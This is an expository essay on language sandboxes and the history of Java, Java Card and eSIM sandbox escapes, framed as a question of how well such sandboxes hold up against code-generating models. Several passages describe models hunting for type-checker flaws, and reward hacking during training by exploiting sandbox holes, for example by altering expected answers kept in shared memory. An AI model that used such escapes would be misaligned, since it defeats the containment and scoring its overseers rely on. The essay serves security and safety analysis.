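# Language sandboxes under optimization pressure from code-generating models

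## What a language sandbox promises and what it depends on

A language sandbox uses the rules of a programming language to confine untrusted code. This code usually runs in the same process as its host program and shares its memory. The language protects the host's data by giving the author of the untrusted code no way to write a program that would reach it. Browsers relied on this protection to run Java applets from unknown websites, and application servers used it to keep hosted programs apart. Developers now apply it to smart contracts (programs that manage assets on a blockchain) and to code that AI agents write and immediately run.

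The usual alternative is a process boundary. An operating system gives each process its own region of memory, the processor blocks any access outside that region, and requests such as opening a file go through the kernel, the system's privileged core. *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, a 2001 survey by Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, describes two drawbacks. Every crossing of the boundary takes time, because the processor has to switch context and the system has to copy data between address spaces. The kernel can also control only the events that pass through it, so it cannot enforce a rule about objects that exist only inside an application. A language can enforce such rules, and the survey argues that it can do so with much less trusted machinery than a modern kernel.

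The idea dates from *Protection in Programming Languages* (Morris, 1973). Morris wanted to protect programs from one another's malfunctions, and remarked that a program nobody has debugged may as well be the work of a malicious enemy. A capable code-generating model may look for flaws in the language itself, because somebody asked it to or because its training happened to reward it for finding them. A sandbox that has contained human programmers' mistakes for years may not contain code from such a model.

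### How a language confines code

The confinement depends on three properties. First, code cannot forge a pointer, because it can get references to objects only through the language's own operations and cannot use arithmetic to turn a number into a reference. Second, code cannot access variables inside another function or fields marked private elsewhere. Third, code can reach a resource only through a value it was given. Such a value is called a capability, and it both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. A file path is not a capability, because any program can write down any path.

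Rees (1996), in *A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus*, built a programming environment on these properties. Its central rule is that a procedure can use only the objects it received when it was created and those its caller passes in. In Rees's running example, Bart offers Lisa a program that sorts numbers. Lisa wants to sort credit card numbers but fears that the program will mail them to Bart. Under the rule, the program cannot send mail without access to a mail channel, so Lisa has to ask what objects it holds. It might still hold a memory cell that Bart can read later, so Rees added a trusted third party, Ned, who inspects the source, compiles it in a fresh environment and refuses any program that might leak its input. No test can decide exactly which programs leak, so Ned's test has to reject some harmless ones too.

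A smaller example shows how much the sandbox depends on types. Suppose a host program wants a guest to read one file. The host opens the file and passes the guest a handle, an object with one public operation, "read", and one private field, the integer that identifies the open file to the operating system. The host also has a password file open under another integer. No function that opens files is in the guest's scope. The guest can call "read", copy the handle and pass it around inside its own code. It can also write the number 7, which may well be the password file's integer, but the type checker rejects a program that passes 7 to "read", because "read" accepts only handles. In nearly the same example, Schneider and colleagues point out that an abstract type can ensure that only integers from the file system's own code reach the file routines, even when file descriptors are integers underneath.

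An unchecked cast makes the compiler treat a value of one type as a value of another without testing it. With just one such cast, the guest can present an integer of its choosing as a handle, or view a handle as a plain record and read or change the number inside. Morris called these impersonation, discovery and alteration. The damage can extend beyond files because the sandbox's own bookkeeping sits in the same memory as the guest. A guest that can pass off numbers as references can in general reach anything the process can reach.

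Static types are only one way to get the effect. Morris proposed seals, which are pairs of functions. One function wraps a value in an opaque packet, and the other unwraps it. Code that has the packet but not the unwrapping function can only pass the packet on. Rees's environment also checked values at run time. In such languages, a flaw in the run-time checks has the same result as a flaw in a static type system.

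### Type soundness

Type soundness means that a program accepted by the type checker never performs an operation its types rule out. The standard way to prove it goes back to *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994), which described execution as step-by-step rewriting of the program and adapted theorems from logic to show that the rewriting preserves types. According to *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024), Robert Harper later reorganised the argument into two theorems.

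For a program with a single thread, let e be the part still to run, σ the contents of memory, and Σ a list of the type that each memory cell should hold. The notation Σ ⊢ (σ, e) : A means that the contents of memory match the types in Σ and that e has type A.

- Preservation: if Σ ⊢ (σ, e) : A and (σ, e) steps to (σ′, e′), then some Σ′ that extends Σ gives Σ′ ⊢ (σ′, e′) : A.
- Progress: if Σ ⊢ (σ, e) : A, then either e is a finished value or (σ, e) can take another step.

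By preservation, a well-typed program stays well-typed after each step, so by progress it never reaches a "stuck" state, meaning one that is unfinished but has no rule for what happens next. A program that tries to add a number to a truth value is stuck, as is one that tries to read a file through the integer 7. This property matters for security because a real processor has no stuck states and carries on with whatever bits it finds.

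The theorem assumes that the whole program passed the checker and that the implementation matches the language's definition. It also depends on run-time checks to catch bad operations that the types cannot rule out. For example, most type systems do not track whether an array index is in range, so the implementation has to test each index as the program runs. The theorem does not cover programs that use unsafe features.

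Even where type soundness applies, it does not protect a module's private state. Timany and colleagues show this with an invented instruction called "gremlin", which either does nothing or picks a memory cell that holds an integer and sets it to 0. Their example module hands out fresh symbols, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on from a private counter, and tests whether a symbol is valid by comparing it with the counter. The language still satisfies progress and preservation with gremlin added, because gremlin only replaces one integer with another. But gremlin can reset the private counter to 0, and then a symbol the module has already handed out fails the test. Soundness also does not limit what a program may do with the functions in its scope. A language that gave every program a function for deleting any file on the disk could still be type-sound.

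### Robust safety

A sandbox needs the stronger property of robust safety. *Robust Safety for Move* (Patrignani and Blackshear, 2021) defines a robustly safe program as one that maintains its key safety properties even when it interacts with arbitrary untrusted code. Morris had much the same goal in 1973, when he considered only properties of a subprogram that hold whatever program text surrounds it.

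Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, proved a theorem of this kind for a small language with functions, shared memory and concurrency. In their introductory example, trusted code creates a private memory cell containing 2 and exports two functions. One returns the cell's contents, and the other asserts that the contents are still 2. Both functions are what they call low values, meaning that no code can extract a direct reference to private state from them. C[e] denotes trusted code e running inside an attacker's program C. If somebody has verified e and shown that it yields a low value, then for every C, no assertion in e ever fails while C[e] runs.

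The proof holds for every attacker program C that contains no assertions of its own, even one that is ill typed or crashes. Assertions are excluded because an attacker could otherwise assert something false and count that as a breach. Crashes do not count as breaches. *The High-Level Benefits of Low-Level Sandboxing* (Sammler, Garg and colleagues, 2020) explains that "never gets stuck" is the wrong goal for a program that runs alongside untrusted code, because that code can always crash it. Since the theorem covers only assertions, it gives no protection against a guest that halts the host or hogs the processor.

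The assumptions differ from those of type soundness and are in some ways more demanding. Someone has to state the trusted code's invariants and prove that the code maintains them, only low values may pass between host and guest, and references must be unforgeable. Sammler and colleagues examined what happens when references can be forged. In their example, a system call for printing misbehaves on numbers above 999, and the trusted code stores 42 in a private cell and prints it. An attacker can make the system call directly with 1000, or guess the cell's address and write 1000 there. Two barriers together restore robust safety, one that keeps the guest out of the host's memory and one that keeps it away from system calls. A language sandbox relies on unforgeable references instead of a separate memory barrier, so a single unchecked cast lets the guest forge references with nothing else to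 keep it out of the host's memory.

When Swasey and colleagues wrote in 2017, web sandboxes such as Google's Caja had relied on capability patterns for years, but nobody had properly formalised what those patterns guaranteed. Patrignani and Blackshear note that proofs of this kind are hard for mainstream languages, partly because separate parts of a program can hold and change the same data. Most deployed sandboxes rely on something weaker, often a soundness proof for a core of the language and a good deal of engineering judgement about the rest.

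### Four routes to failure

An unsoundness bug is a flaw in a type system or checker that lets it accept a program that breaks the guarantee. The flaw can be in the rules, when two features that are harmless separately combine to admit a bad program, or in the checker, when it applies correct rules incorrectly. Either way, the guest gets the effect of an unchecked cast without writing one. The result is often type confusion, in which the runtime treats a value of one type as a value of another. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues) describes the typical harm, in which code appears to clear a field in its own harmless object but actually clears one in the object that holds the runtime's security settings.

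Reflection, a program's ability to inspect and change its own classes, functions and objects while it runs, can defeat a sandbox without any bug. Programmers value it for debuggers and testing tools, but it can also read and write private fields. Timany and colleagues invented gremlin as a caricature of this feature of Java, which has let programmers block reflection from private state since version 9. All the types remain correct when reflection changes a private field, so a soundness proof doesn't protect against it. The sandbox's designers have to deny the guest access to reflection or put it behind a permission check.

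Escape hatches are deliberate features that switch a guarantee off, such as unchecked casts in OCaml and Haskell or blocks marked "unsafe" in Rust. A foreign function interface (FFI), which lets a program call code written in another language, has the same effect, because the first language's guarantees do not extend to that code. It is fairly easy to forbid the guest to use any of these, but the libraries it depends on use them for speed or because the type system is too strict for some legitimate purpose. A library's author typically argues, informally, that the unsafe operation is harmless because the library keeps the relevant data private. Timany and colleagues want to replace such arguments with proofs. In their approach, an unsafe component counts as well typed if somebody proves that it behaves as its type requires, and any program that passes the checker can then use it safely. Each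 such component needs its own proof, which no algorithm can supply in general.

That leaves library code with too much privilege. Suppose the guest with the single file handle may also call the host's logging function, which writes to whatever path the caller supplies. The guest can now overwrite files of its choice without forging anything or reading a private field. The logging function is a confused deputy, trusted code that untrusted code tricks into using its greater privileges. Holzinger and colleagues found confused deputies among the main weaknesses behind real attacks on Java. A robust-safety proof would expose the mistake only if someone had specified "the guest cannot cause writes to other files" as a property to prove. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) require two separate properties. Capability safety, which depends on memory safety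 and strong typing, means that code cannot forge capabilities. Capability completeness means that every effect that matters for safety requires a capability. The logging function violates completeness, and no improvement to the type checker would fix it.

### The compiler and the hardware

So far this section has dealt with source code, which processors do not run directly. The trusted computing base of a guarantee is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for it to hold. For a language sandbox, that includes the compiler or interpreter, the runtime and the chip. Georges (2023) points out in *Designing and Proving Robust Safety of Efficient Capability Machine Programs* that safe languages compile to low-level languages that cannot enforce the same guarantees. If an optimiser deletes an array bounds check that it wrongly treats as redundant, the machine code can read outside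 the array even though the source program is correct.

Schneider and colleagues saw the difficulty and favoured certifying compilers, which emit machine code together with evidence that the code obeys the policy. A separate checker examines the evidence, so the compiler can be large, complex and untrusted as long as the checker is right. One such checker took about six pages of C. Proof checkers for mathematics rely on the same approach. The checker still depends on the software and hardware beneath it. Rees remarked that users trust the administrator's software, the administrator trusts the manufacturer, the manufacturer trusts the chip factories, and the factories trust the physicists. Information can also leak when the hardware and code are both correct. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, because a guest could reveal one bit of a secret by running longer when the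 bit is 1.

### Optimization pressure

The theorems cover every program. A checker with an obscure bug satisfies them for nearly every program, which is almost as good for ordinary purposes. If one in a million programs of the kind people write would trigger the bug, a programmer who writes a thousand programs has about a 0.1% chance of ever encountering it, and will probably then see a baffling crash, rearrange the code and move on. Morris's comparison of buggy programs to enemies fails here, because a buggy program triggers the checker's bug only by chance, while an enemy looks for it deliberately.

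Optimization pressure is any process that favours code scoring well on some test. It comes in two forms. The simpler form is a model that a security team or an attacker has told to search for flaws. Such a model need not write ordinary programs. It can read the checker's source and old bug reports, combine features that nobody uses together, submit the result, read the error message and try again. The outcome then depends on how many guided attempts the search takes, and the one-in-a-million figure has little bearing on it. Odersky and colleagues saw a harmless version of this loop: agents whose code failed to compile read the compiler's diagnostics and usually repaired the code within one or two retries. The same feedback would help a model used for an attack, so their design treats the model as a possible attacker.

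The other form of pressure arises during reinforcement learning, without anyone asking the model to find a flaw. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If an attempt gains points by exploiting a hole in the sandbox, for example by altering the expected answers that the scoring program keeps in the same memory, training reinforces it like any other success. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, and it can happen even if the model has no notion of an attack.

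Even a rare bug is likely to be hit if a model makes enough attempts. If each attempt hits the bug with probability p, the chance of at least one hit in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 63% when p is one in a million and N is a million. Training that rewards a hit also raises p, whereas a human programmer who runs into the bug avoids it afterwards. If each round of training doubled the odds (an invented rate, for illustration), twenty rounds would raise p from one in a million to slightly more than one half.

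The two forms do not find the same flaws. Training reinforces an escape only if it earns points, however dangerous the escape might be elsewhere. The model must also find the escape by chance before training can reinforce it. If an escape takes ten exact steps, none of which earns points alone, trial and error may never find it, but a model that has read the checker's source and is looking for a way through can plan all ten.

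## The Java sandbox, 1995 to 2025

Sun Microsystems released Java in mid-1995 as part of HotJava, a web browser, and Netscape soon licensed it for Navigator, the leading browser. A web page could now carry an applet, a small program that the browser downloaded and ran. The user had no reason to trust the applet's author, so the browser let it do little beyond drawing on the screen and connecting to the server it came from. Java kept this sandbox for almost thirty years, first under Sun and then under Oracle. Eauvidoum and disk noise report in *Twenty years of Escaping the Java Sandbox* that flaws allowing a complete bypass affected every major version. Many of the exploits (programs that use a flaw to break out) are public, so researchers have been able to count the flaws behind them.

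### Verification, loading and permission

Java compilers produce bytecode, which is a list of instructions for an abstract computer called the Java Virtual Machine (JVM). The browser receives only the bytecode, which an attacker can write by hand, so the JVM cannot assume that a compiler has checked it. A component called the bytecode verifier therefore type-checks each untrusted class before it runs. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, explain why this is harder than checking source code. A compiler can check an expression by checking its parts, but bytecode is a flat sequence with jumps, so the verifier has to show that every path to an instruction leaves the machine's working values with the same types. Some checks have to wait until the program runs. For example, Java accepts an array of a narrower type where a program expects an array of a wider one, so the JVM has to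 test an object's type when a program stores it in an array.

A class loader fetches bytecode and turns it into a class inside the JVM. Applets from different sources get different loaders, and each loader has its own set of names, so applets from two sources can each define a class called "Player" without interfering. The loader also affects which permissions a class gets. The bootstrap loader loads Java's own library classes, which have every permission, while application classes start with very few.

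Some library classes can write to raw memory or define new classes that hold every permission. Java puts them in restricted packages, which class loaders are supposed to withhold from untrusted code. Holzinger and colleagues point out that untrusted code that gets hold of a restricted class some other way can use it without passing any more checks, so the class works as a capability. The first release of Java 7 had four restricted packages, and Java 8 had 47 by update 92.

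Guests can use much of the rest of the library, including the classes for files and networking, subject to checks by a component called the Security Manager. Before a library method opens a file, it calls the Security Manager, which triggers an inspection of the call stack, the list of methods that have started and not yet finished. Each method belongs to a class, and each class has a set of permissions. The basic rule grants a permission only if every class on the stack has it, so a guest that lacks permission to open a file can't get around the rule by having a trusted method open it. Stack inspection thus directly addresses the confused deputy problem. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues describe other vendors that built capability systems for Java in the 1990s, while Netscape and Microsoft extended stack inspection.

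The basic rule is too strict for ordinary use. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, a formal proposal for changing Java, gives the example of a program that needs the local time but is not allowed to read files. To find the time, the library must read its time-zone database, which is a file. The library's time code therefore calls a method named doPrivileged, which lets trusted code use its own permissions even when its callers lack them. Stack inspection then stops at the class that made this call, cₖ, so the rule checks only c₁ to cₖ and ignores all earlier callers, including the guest. The JVM cannot check whether the library's use of doPrivileged is safe. The time code is safe because its caller does not choose which file it reads. A library method that used doPrivileged to read any file its caller named would be a confused deputy.

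A few methods, called caller-sensitive methods, check only their immediate caller. One loads a class by name, using the loader that loaded its immediate caller. Others give access to the members of a class and skip the permission check if the immediate caller is trusted. If a guest can get a library class to make the call, the guest receives what the library class would have received. The use of doPrivileged is at least explicit in a method's code. Trusted code can also lend its privileges just by calling a caller-sensitive method, and its programmer may not realize that the call does this.

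The JVM keeps its reference to the Security Manager in a private field, and if that field is null, the library makes no permission checks. Dean and colleagues observed that Java relies on its type system to protect the Security Manager, which should be tamper-proof if the type system is sound. Guest code can therefore turn off all permission checks by exploiting a single suitable flaw in the verifier, a class loader or a trusted method.

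### Flaws in the type rules

Researchers at Princeton University found security holes within months of the release. *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser* (Wallach and Dean, 1995) demonstrated several attacks, some of which exploited browser code that failed to enforce its own access rules. The following year, Dean and colleagues published a longer list that also covered Netscape's browser.

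Many of the entries are ordinary mistakes. For example, the rule that an applet may connect only to its home server relied on address records that an attacker's server could supply. A much worse flaw was that the verifier accepted some bytecode that the Java language prohibits, which let an applet get its own class loader. A class loader determines which class a name refers to, so the applet could make one name refer to different classes in different parts of a program. The JVM would then treat an object of one class as an object of the other, and this type confusion let the applet change the Security Manager's private variables.

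The Princeton diagnosis still holds up. Java had no formal description of its type system, so nobody could prove the verifier correct, and nobody had identified the trusted computing base. The Security Manager also fell short as a reference monitor, a component that checks every access and must be tamper-proof, simple and precise enough to verify, and always invoked. It was not always invoked, because the library's programmers had to remember to call it before each sensitive operation. If they forgot, guest code got access. This flaw was unrelated to types; Java lacked what Odersky and colleagues call capability completeness.

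Saraswat (1997) showed in *Java is not type-safe* that a program allowed to define class loaders could cause the confusion over names in ordinary Java, without a gap in the verifier. He confirmed this on Sun's JDK 1.1.3. The fault was in the design. Inside a running JVM, a type is properly a pair (N, L), where N is the name of the class and L is the loader that defined it. The description of the JVM included this definition, but the JVM did not take full account of L when it linked one class to another. It could therefore treat (N, L) and (N, L′) as the same type even when the two classes shared only their name.

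Saraswat gave a condition on class loaders that is necessary and sufficient to rule this out. HotJava's loaders appeared to meet it, so applets probably could not exploit the flaw. He also proposed a repair to the linking step that would not slow programs down. In December 2002, he told a type theory mailing list that the designers had fixed the problem "after some careful thinking". *Type safety in the JVM* (Coglio and Goldberg, 2001) describes subtle bugs in the Java 2 SDK 1.2 verifier that again allowed type confusion through class loaders. Coglio and Goldberg found the bugs while writing formal specifications for parts of the JVM, the kind of work the Princeton group had complained was missing.

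### Attacks through memory errors

By 2003 researchers had proved the JVM's type system sound and had machine-checked proofs for subsets of it. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) challenged an assumption shared by all these proofs, that the computer faithfully executes its instructions. A cosmic ray or excessive heat can flip a bit in memory after the verifier has checked the program, and the program then reads back a different value from the one it wrote.

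The attack uses an applet that is well typed and passes the verifier. The applet fills most of the available memory with references, arranged so that almost any flipped bit makes a reference of one type point to an object of another type. It then waits for a memory error. Once a reference points to the wrong type, the applet can read and write all of the process's memory.

The applet's success rate depends on how many bits in memory it can exploit. On IBM's JVM, its references filled about 86% of the program's address space, and flipping any of 26 of the 32 bits in a reference was enough, which gives a success rate of about 70% (0.86 × 26/32). The rate was lower when the error could fall anywhere in the computer's physical memory, much of which the applet did not control. Govindavajhala and Appel flipped one random bit in each of 3,032 trials on IBM's JVM, and the applet took over in 998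 of them (33%). On Sun's JVM, it took over in 112 of 292 trials (38%). They also produced real memory errors by heating the chips to 100°C.

Many of the bit flips did no harm, so an attacker can wait for another. If each error leads to a takeover with probability p and a crash with probability q, the chance of a takeover before any crash is p/(p + q). This was about 71% for the IBM machine, and a more cautious version of the applet raised it to about 94%. Error-correcting memory is an obvious defence, but cheap PCs of the time usually lacked it. The attack also applies to proof-carrying code, which relies on the same kind of evidence checker as a certifying compiler, because memory can change after the checker approves the program.

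The paper also cites an earlier estimate that a random error in the machine code of ssh, a remote login program, would compromise security with a probability of about 0.1%. That figure and the applet's 70% concern errors in different parts of memory, so their ratio means little. Still, much of the gap must exist because Govindavajhala and Appel designed their applet to turn memory errors into security failures, while ssh was not written for that purpose.

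### The wave of 2012 and 2013

In late 2012 and early 2013, attackers exploited many new Java flaws, some before Oracle had patched them. *Understanding caller-sensitive method vulnerabilities* (2015) lists several kinds: unguarded calls to caller-sensitive methods, unsafe uses of doPrivileged, and faults in serialization, which converts objects to bytes and back. These are mainly mistakes in the library. Oracle patched the flaws quickly and moved to four scheduled patch releases a year. Eauvidoum and disk noise count more than 20 Java vulnerabilities found by Security Explorations, a Polish research firm, in 2012 and 2013. In 2014, the makers of the main browsers began to disable the interface that ran applets. Research on the sandbox seems to have slowed after that, although another escape by type confusion appeared in 2018.

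In 2016, Holzinger and colleagues made the most thorough study of these attacks. They collected 87 public exploits, 52 from Security Explorations, 22 from the attack toolkit Metasploit and the rest from smaller collections. Sixty-four targeted Oracle's version of Java, 22 IBM's and one Apple's. The catalogued flaws behind them dated from 2003 to 2013. To test an exploit that aimed at a full escape, the researchers ran it with the default Security Manager on and checked whether the Security Manager was still there afterwards. They discarded exploits that did not work, cut the others down to the essential lines and merged those that did the same thing in the same way.

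This left 61 working exploits. Fifty-six bypassed the sandbox completely, three leaked information and two only denied service. The researchers then split each exploit into steps, described by what each step achieved rather than the bug behind it. For example, several unrelated bugs make the step "load arbitrary classes" possible. The researchers found 27 kinds of step that depended on flaws and ten that used Java's intended features, and grouped them into nine weaknesses. Most exploits used more than one weakness, so the counts below add up to far more than 61.

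| Weakness | What the guest gains | Exploits, of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use of restricted classes | Dangerous library classes that are off limits | 32 (52%) |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Classes that its loader should refuse | 31 (51%) |
| Unauthorized definition of privileged classes | Classes of its own with every permission | 31 (51%) |
| Reflective access to methods and fields | Private parts of library classes | 28 (45%) |
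| Confused deputies | Calls that seem to come from trusted code | 22 (36%) |
| Caller sensitivity | Privileges based on the immediate caller | 22 (36%) |
| Method handles | Access like that of reflection, by another interface | 21 (34%) |
| Serialization and type confusion | Objects in forbidden states or with the wrong type | 9 (15%) |
| Privileged code execution | Code that passes any permission check | 7 (11%) |

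The largest group, 31 exploits, used a restricted class. They typically loaded the class, gained access to its methods and called them. In this group, 22 exploits obtained the class or the access by combining a confused deputy with a caller-sensitive method. Another 28 exploits needed only a single step, and the remaining two combined other flaws to access private library fields.

Most of these escapes exploited the library rather than the type rules. Restricted classes appear in 52% of the exploits and reflective access in 45%, compared with 15% for serialization and type confusion combined. Five of the nine exploits in that combined category used serialization without type confusion, so type confusion appears in only four of the 61, or about 7%. In most of the other cases, the guest used an object according to its type but should never have had access to it, so a perfect verifier would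 have stopped few of these attacks.

Because 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one firm, the percentages partly reflect what that firm chose to look for. The 2015 paper's list of flaw types supports the general picture, since it too consists mainly of library mistakes. But a 2013 study by Gorenc and Spelman, summarised by Eauvidoum and disk noise, found that although unsafe reflection was the most common kind of flaw among 120 Java vulnerabilities, attackers exploited type confusion most. Library mistakes may be more numerous, while a good type confusion bug may be more convenient because it gives access to everything at once. Holzinger's table therefore does not establish that type soundness hardly matters.

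The exploits also had interchangeable parts. The 61 programs used only 33 different combinations of steps, and many differed only in which bug supplied a given step. Patches often fixed one bug but left the rest of the combination usable, so attackers could substitute a similar bug. One exploit for a 2013 flaw in Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on Java 8 update 74. A model that searches for flaws can therefore start from a combination that works and look only for a bug to replace the patched one, which is a much smaller search than finding a new attack from nothing.

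Holzinger and colleagues thought redesign could help, since replacing the main caller-sensitive methods would have disabled 22 of the 61 exploits. Only four exploits abused code that raised its privileges explicitly, while more than 20 abused privileges that the library granted implicitly. The researchers took this as a sign that programmers control explicit grants more easily, though they wanted more evidence. The single-step attacks had no common remedy because they relied on unrelated mistakes in different components.

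### Why Oracle gave up the Security Manager

In *JEP 411*, Mullan (2021) proposed retiring the Security Manager, and Java 17 marked it for removal. He notes that Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so their code could feasibly call the Security Manager before any sensitive operation. Java 1.1 expanded the library with database connections, reflection, serialization and remote calls. In Java 1.2, the designers extended the permission system from applets to all code, hoping to contain accidental flaws in local programs as well as malice in remote ones. Every program would start without permissions, and users would grant the ones it needed.

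Few people used it this way. A developer had to identify every permission that a program required, because Java offered no way to restrict only one kind of access. Stack inspection made this worse because it checks every caller, so developers usually had to grant a library's permissions to the application that called it too, even if the application had no other use for them. The checks were also slow enough that Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line.

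Meanwhile the original purpose had disappeared by 2018, when Oracle removed the applet plug-in from its JDK. Mullan adds that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software problems on a 2020 industry list. It also could not stop attacks based on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time and may leave traces of secret data.

Mullan and Buckley then proposed disabling the Security Manager, and the change took effect in Java 24, in 2025. Trying to start Java with the Security Manager now produces an error, and the JVM exits. Mullan and Buckley reported that keeping it had required more than 1,000 library methods to check permissions and more than 1,200 to raise their own privileges, and that Java's core library group had to review every change to any of them. In their experience, most of the few applications that enabled the Security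 Manager granted all permissions to their code anyway.

The sandbox was also hard to secure because it had so many privilege-raising methods. Suppose that each of the 1,200 methods had an independent 0.1% chance of letting untrusted code do something it should not (an invented rate, for illustration). The chance that all the methods were safe would be 0.999^1200, or about 30%. A model with the source code could go through every method, while a human attacker would have to choose which ones to read.

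Oracle disabled the Security Manager mainly because it took too much work to maintain and few programs used it. Those reasons leave open whether anyone could build a sound sandbox inside the JVM. Java still has its verifier and memory safety, and newer versions have stronger boundaries between modules, but it no longer tries to give different permissions to different code in the same process. To sandbox Java code, Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* recommends containers, hypervisors (which run separate virtual machines) or the operating system's own restrictions, all of which put the boundary around the whole Java process. Mullan notes that Microsoft's .NET, a similar platform, has also dropped such permission checks.

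### Java Card and eSIMs

A Java sandbox is still in use on smart cards. Java Card is a version of Java for chips with very little memory, such as those in SIM and bank cards, and Oracle says nearly six billion devices ship with it each year. Its applet firewall, which separates the applets on a card, depends on memory safety much as the Security Manager did.

In March 2019 Security Explorations announced that it had verified 18 flaws in Oracle's Java Card 3.1 software. By the time SecurityWeek published *Oracle, Gemalto Downplay Java Card Vulnerabilities*, the total had grown to 34, including some specific to the SIM manufacturer Gemalto. Most of the flaws were missing type checks in the code that executes bytecode instructions. A malicious applet could use them to reach all of a card's memory and break through the firewall. The firm's founder, Gowdiak (2019), acknowledged that an attacker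 would first have to load the applet, which requires either the card's secret keys or another weakness.

Oracle replied that the flaws were in a reference implementation not intended for production use, and that its verifier could detect the malicious applets. Gemalto said that its products did not use Oracle's implementation. It also refused to count the first flaw specific to its own cards as a vulnerability, because an attacker would need to load a malicious applet. Gemalto was in effect relying on the keys instead of the sandbox, which exists to contain malicious applets. Security Explorations objected to Oracle's reply because the verifier runs on a separate computer before the applet reaches the card, so an attacker can skip it. The firm also reported a flaw in a Gemalto SIM card that let an attacker load applets by text message without authentication.

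In 2025, Security Explorations took control of an eUICC, a chip that stores mobile subscriptions as software profiles (eSIMs), made by the company Kigen. The researchers had physical access to the chip and used publicly known keys to install an applet that no verifier had approved. The keys were for installing applets in older versions of a test profile that GSMA, the mobile operators' association, publishes for checking a device's radio. According to Security Explorations' *eSIM security*, the attack relied on the same type confusion as two of the flaws from 2019.

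Security Explorations extracted the private key that identifies the chip. It used the key, along with subscriptions it had bought, to download readable profiles from several operators, including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. These profiles contain the subscriber's and operator's secret keys. Kigen had added type checks to almost all of the roughly 180 bytecode instructions, but the checks covered only part of the type information, and Security Explorations found more than 100 places where they failed.

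Kigen and Security Explorations disagreed about what was at fault. Kigen's security bulletin, *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025), attributes the vulnerability to the GSMA test profile and reports that all customers have received a patch. Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 but, as SecurityWeek reported, rated the impact as medium. The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025) reports Kigen's position that an attacker needs physical access and that the attack affected a product variant for development use. Security Explorations considers the faulty virtual machine the real problem and the test profile only an entry point. In July 2025 it found the same core flaws in another brand's card, which the seller had told it was unaffected.

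In a reply reproduced in full in Security Explorations' *ORACLE RESPONSE TO eUICC COMPROMISE NOTIFICATION* (2025), Oracle again denied that Java Card itself was flawed and stressed that the specification requires bytecode verification before an applet runs. Verification may happen off the device, but whoever deploys the applet must then ensure that nobody later alters it in a way that breaks the verified constraints. Oracle is right about the specification, but *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard* (2025) explains that engineers generally assume the verifier needs more computing resources than many of these chips have. Some have only tens of kilobytes of memory. A card that cannot run the verifier needs another way to tell verified code from unverified code, and here it had only the installation keys, which were public.

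GSMA's *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (June 2025) gave the industry a first set of recommendations, including verifying third-party applets before installation. In a letter that Security Explorations published, GSMA added that the new test profile uses confidential installation keys that differ between profiles. GSMA was also drafting eSIM specifications that would make verification mandatory. Kigen went further and blocked all applet installation in test profiles, explaining that "there is currently no reliable method to enforce bytecode verification".

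## Unsound type systems in Java, Scala, Rust and Haskell

The Java sandbox checked bytecode, which an attacker can write without using a Java compiler, so it never depended on the Java language's type checker. This mattered because Java's type system had a flaw. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) presents short programs that turn a value of any type into a value of any other type without a cast. Java and Scala, a separate language that also compiles to bytecode, both had the flaw from 2004, the year Java gained generics and Scala had its first public release.

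### How null defeats the type checker

A generic class takes other types as arguments, so Java has lists of numbers and lists of strings. A class can also restrict its arguments. Suppose a class called Totals accepts only kinds of number. A programmer can leave the argument open by writing a wildcard, which means "Totals of some type". The compiler gives the unknown type a temporary name, X, and collects constraints on it. Some come from the programmer, and the compiler adds others, such as that X must be a kind of number because Totals accepts nothing else. Some Java libraries need these added constraints to compile.

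The compiler's reasoning is valid as long as there is an actual object. Nobody can create a Totals object for strings, so any object of type Totals of X is evidence that X is a kind of number. The notation T ≤ U means that T is a subtype of U, so a program may use a T wherever it needs a U. If the programmer's constraint gives T ≤ X and the class's restriction gives X ≤ U, then T ≤ U follows. When T is not really a subtype of U, no object of type Totals of X can exist, and code that relies on the conclusion should never run. But null, Java's value for "no object", belongs to every class type, so a program can supply null in place of the evidence and still convert a T to a U.

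Scala has the same problem in a different feature. A Scala object can have a type of its own. For example, each graph can have its own vertex type, so a program cannot pass one graph's vertex to another graph. If the object is null, no actual type has to satisfy the constraints declared on its type. Banning the word "null" from programs would not help, at least in Java, because an object's fields hold null until its constructor fills them in. Amin and Tate gave a version of their Java program that never mentions null.

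Amin and Tate prefer to allow types with contradictory constraints and check the constraints only where soundness depends on them, such as where a program creates an object. They argue that rejecting such types outright is fragile, because the compiler produces them during its own calculations even when no programmer writes them.

### Why the flaw lasted twelve years

Geoffrey Washburn reported the Scala hole in 2008, and Scala's developers deferred the issue. Nobody noticed the Java hole until 2016, although researchers had proved many versions of Java sound. Those versions were small cores, because the whole language is too large for a proof. The best known, Featherweight Java, left out null, which did no harm at first because its rules are compatible with null. Later researchers extended it with generics and wildcards and proved their additions sound, but they did not put null back. Two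 of the resulting systems are incompatible with it.

The proofs were correct for the languages they described, but those descriptions left out a feature that the flaw depends on. Amin and Tate point out that checking the proofs by machine would therefore not have exposed the flaw. An earlier example of a type system with this kind of problem is ML, which combined generic types with mutable memory. Its designers noticed the danger in their first publication, but the modern solution took about ten years to develop.

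Amin and Tate found their examples by studying a soundness proof for Scala's core and finding a step that fails once the language has null. This is a much better way to search than trying strange programs at random. A model that can read a proof and a language manual could look for the same kind of mismatch between the two.

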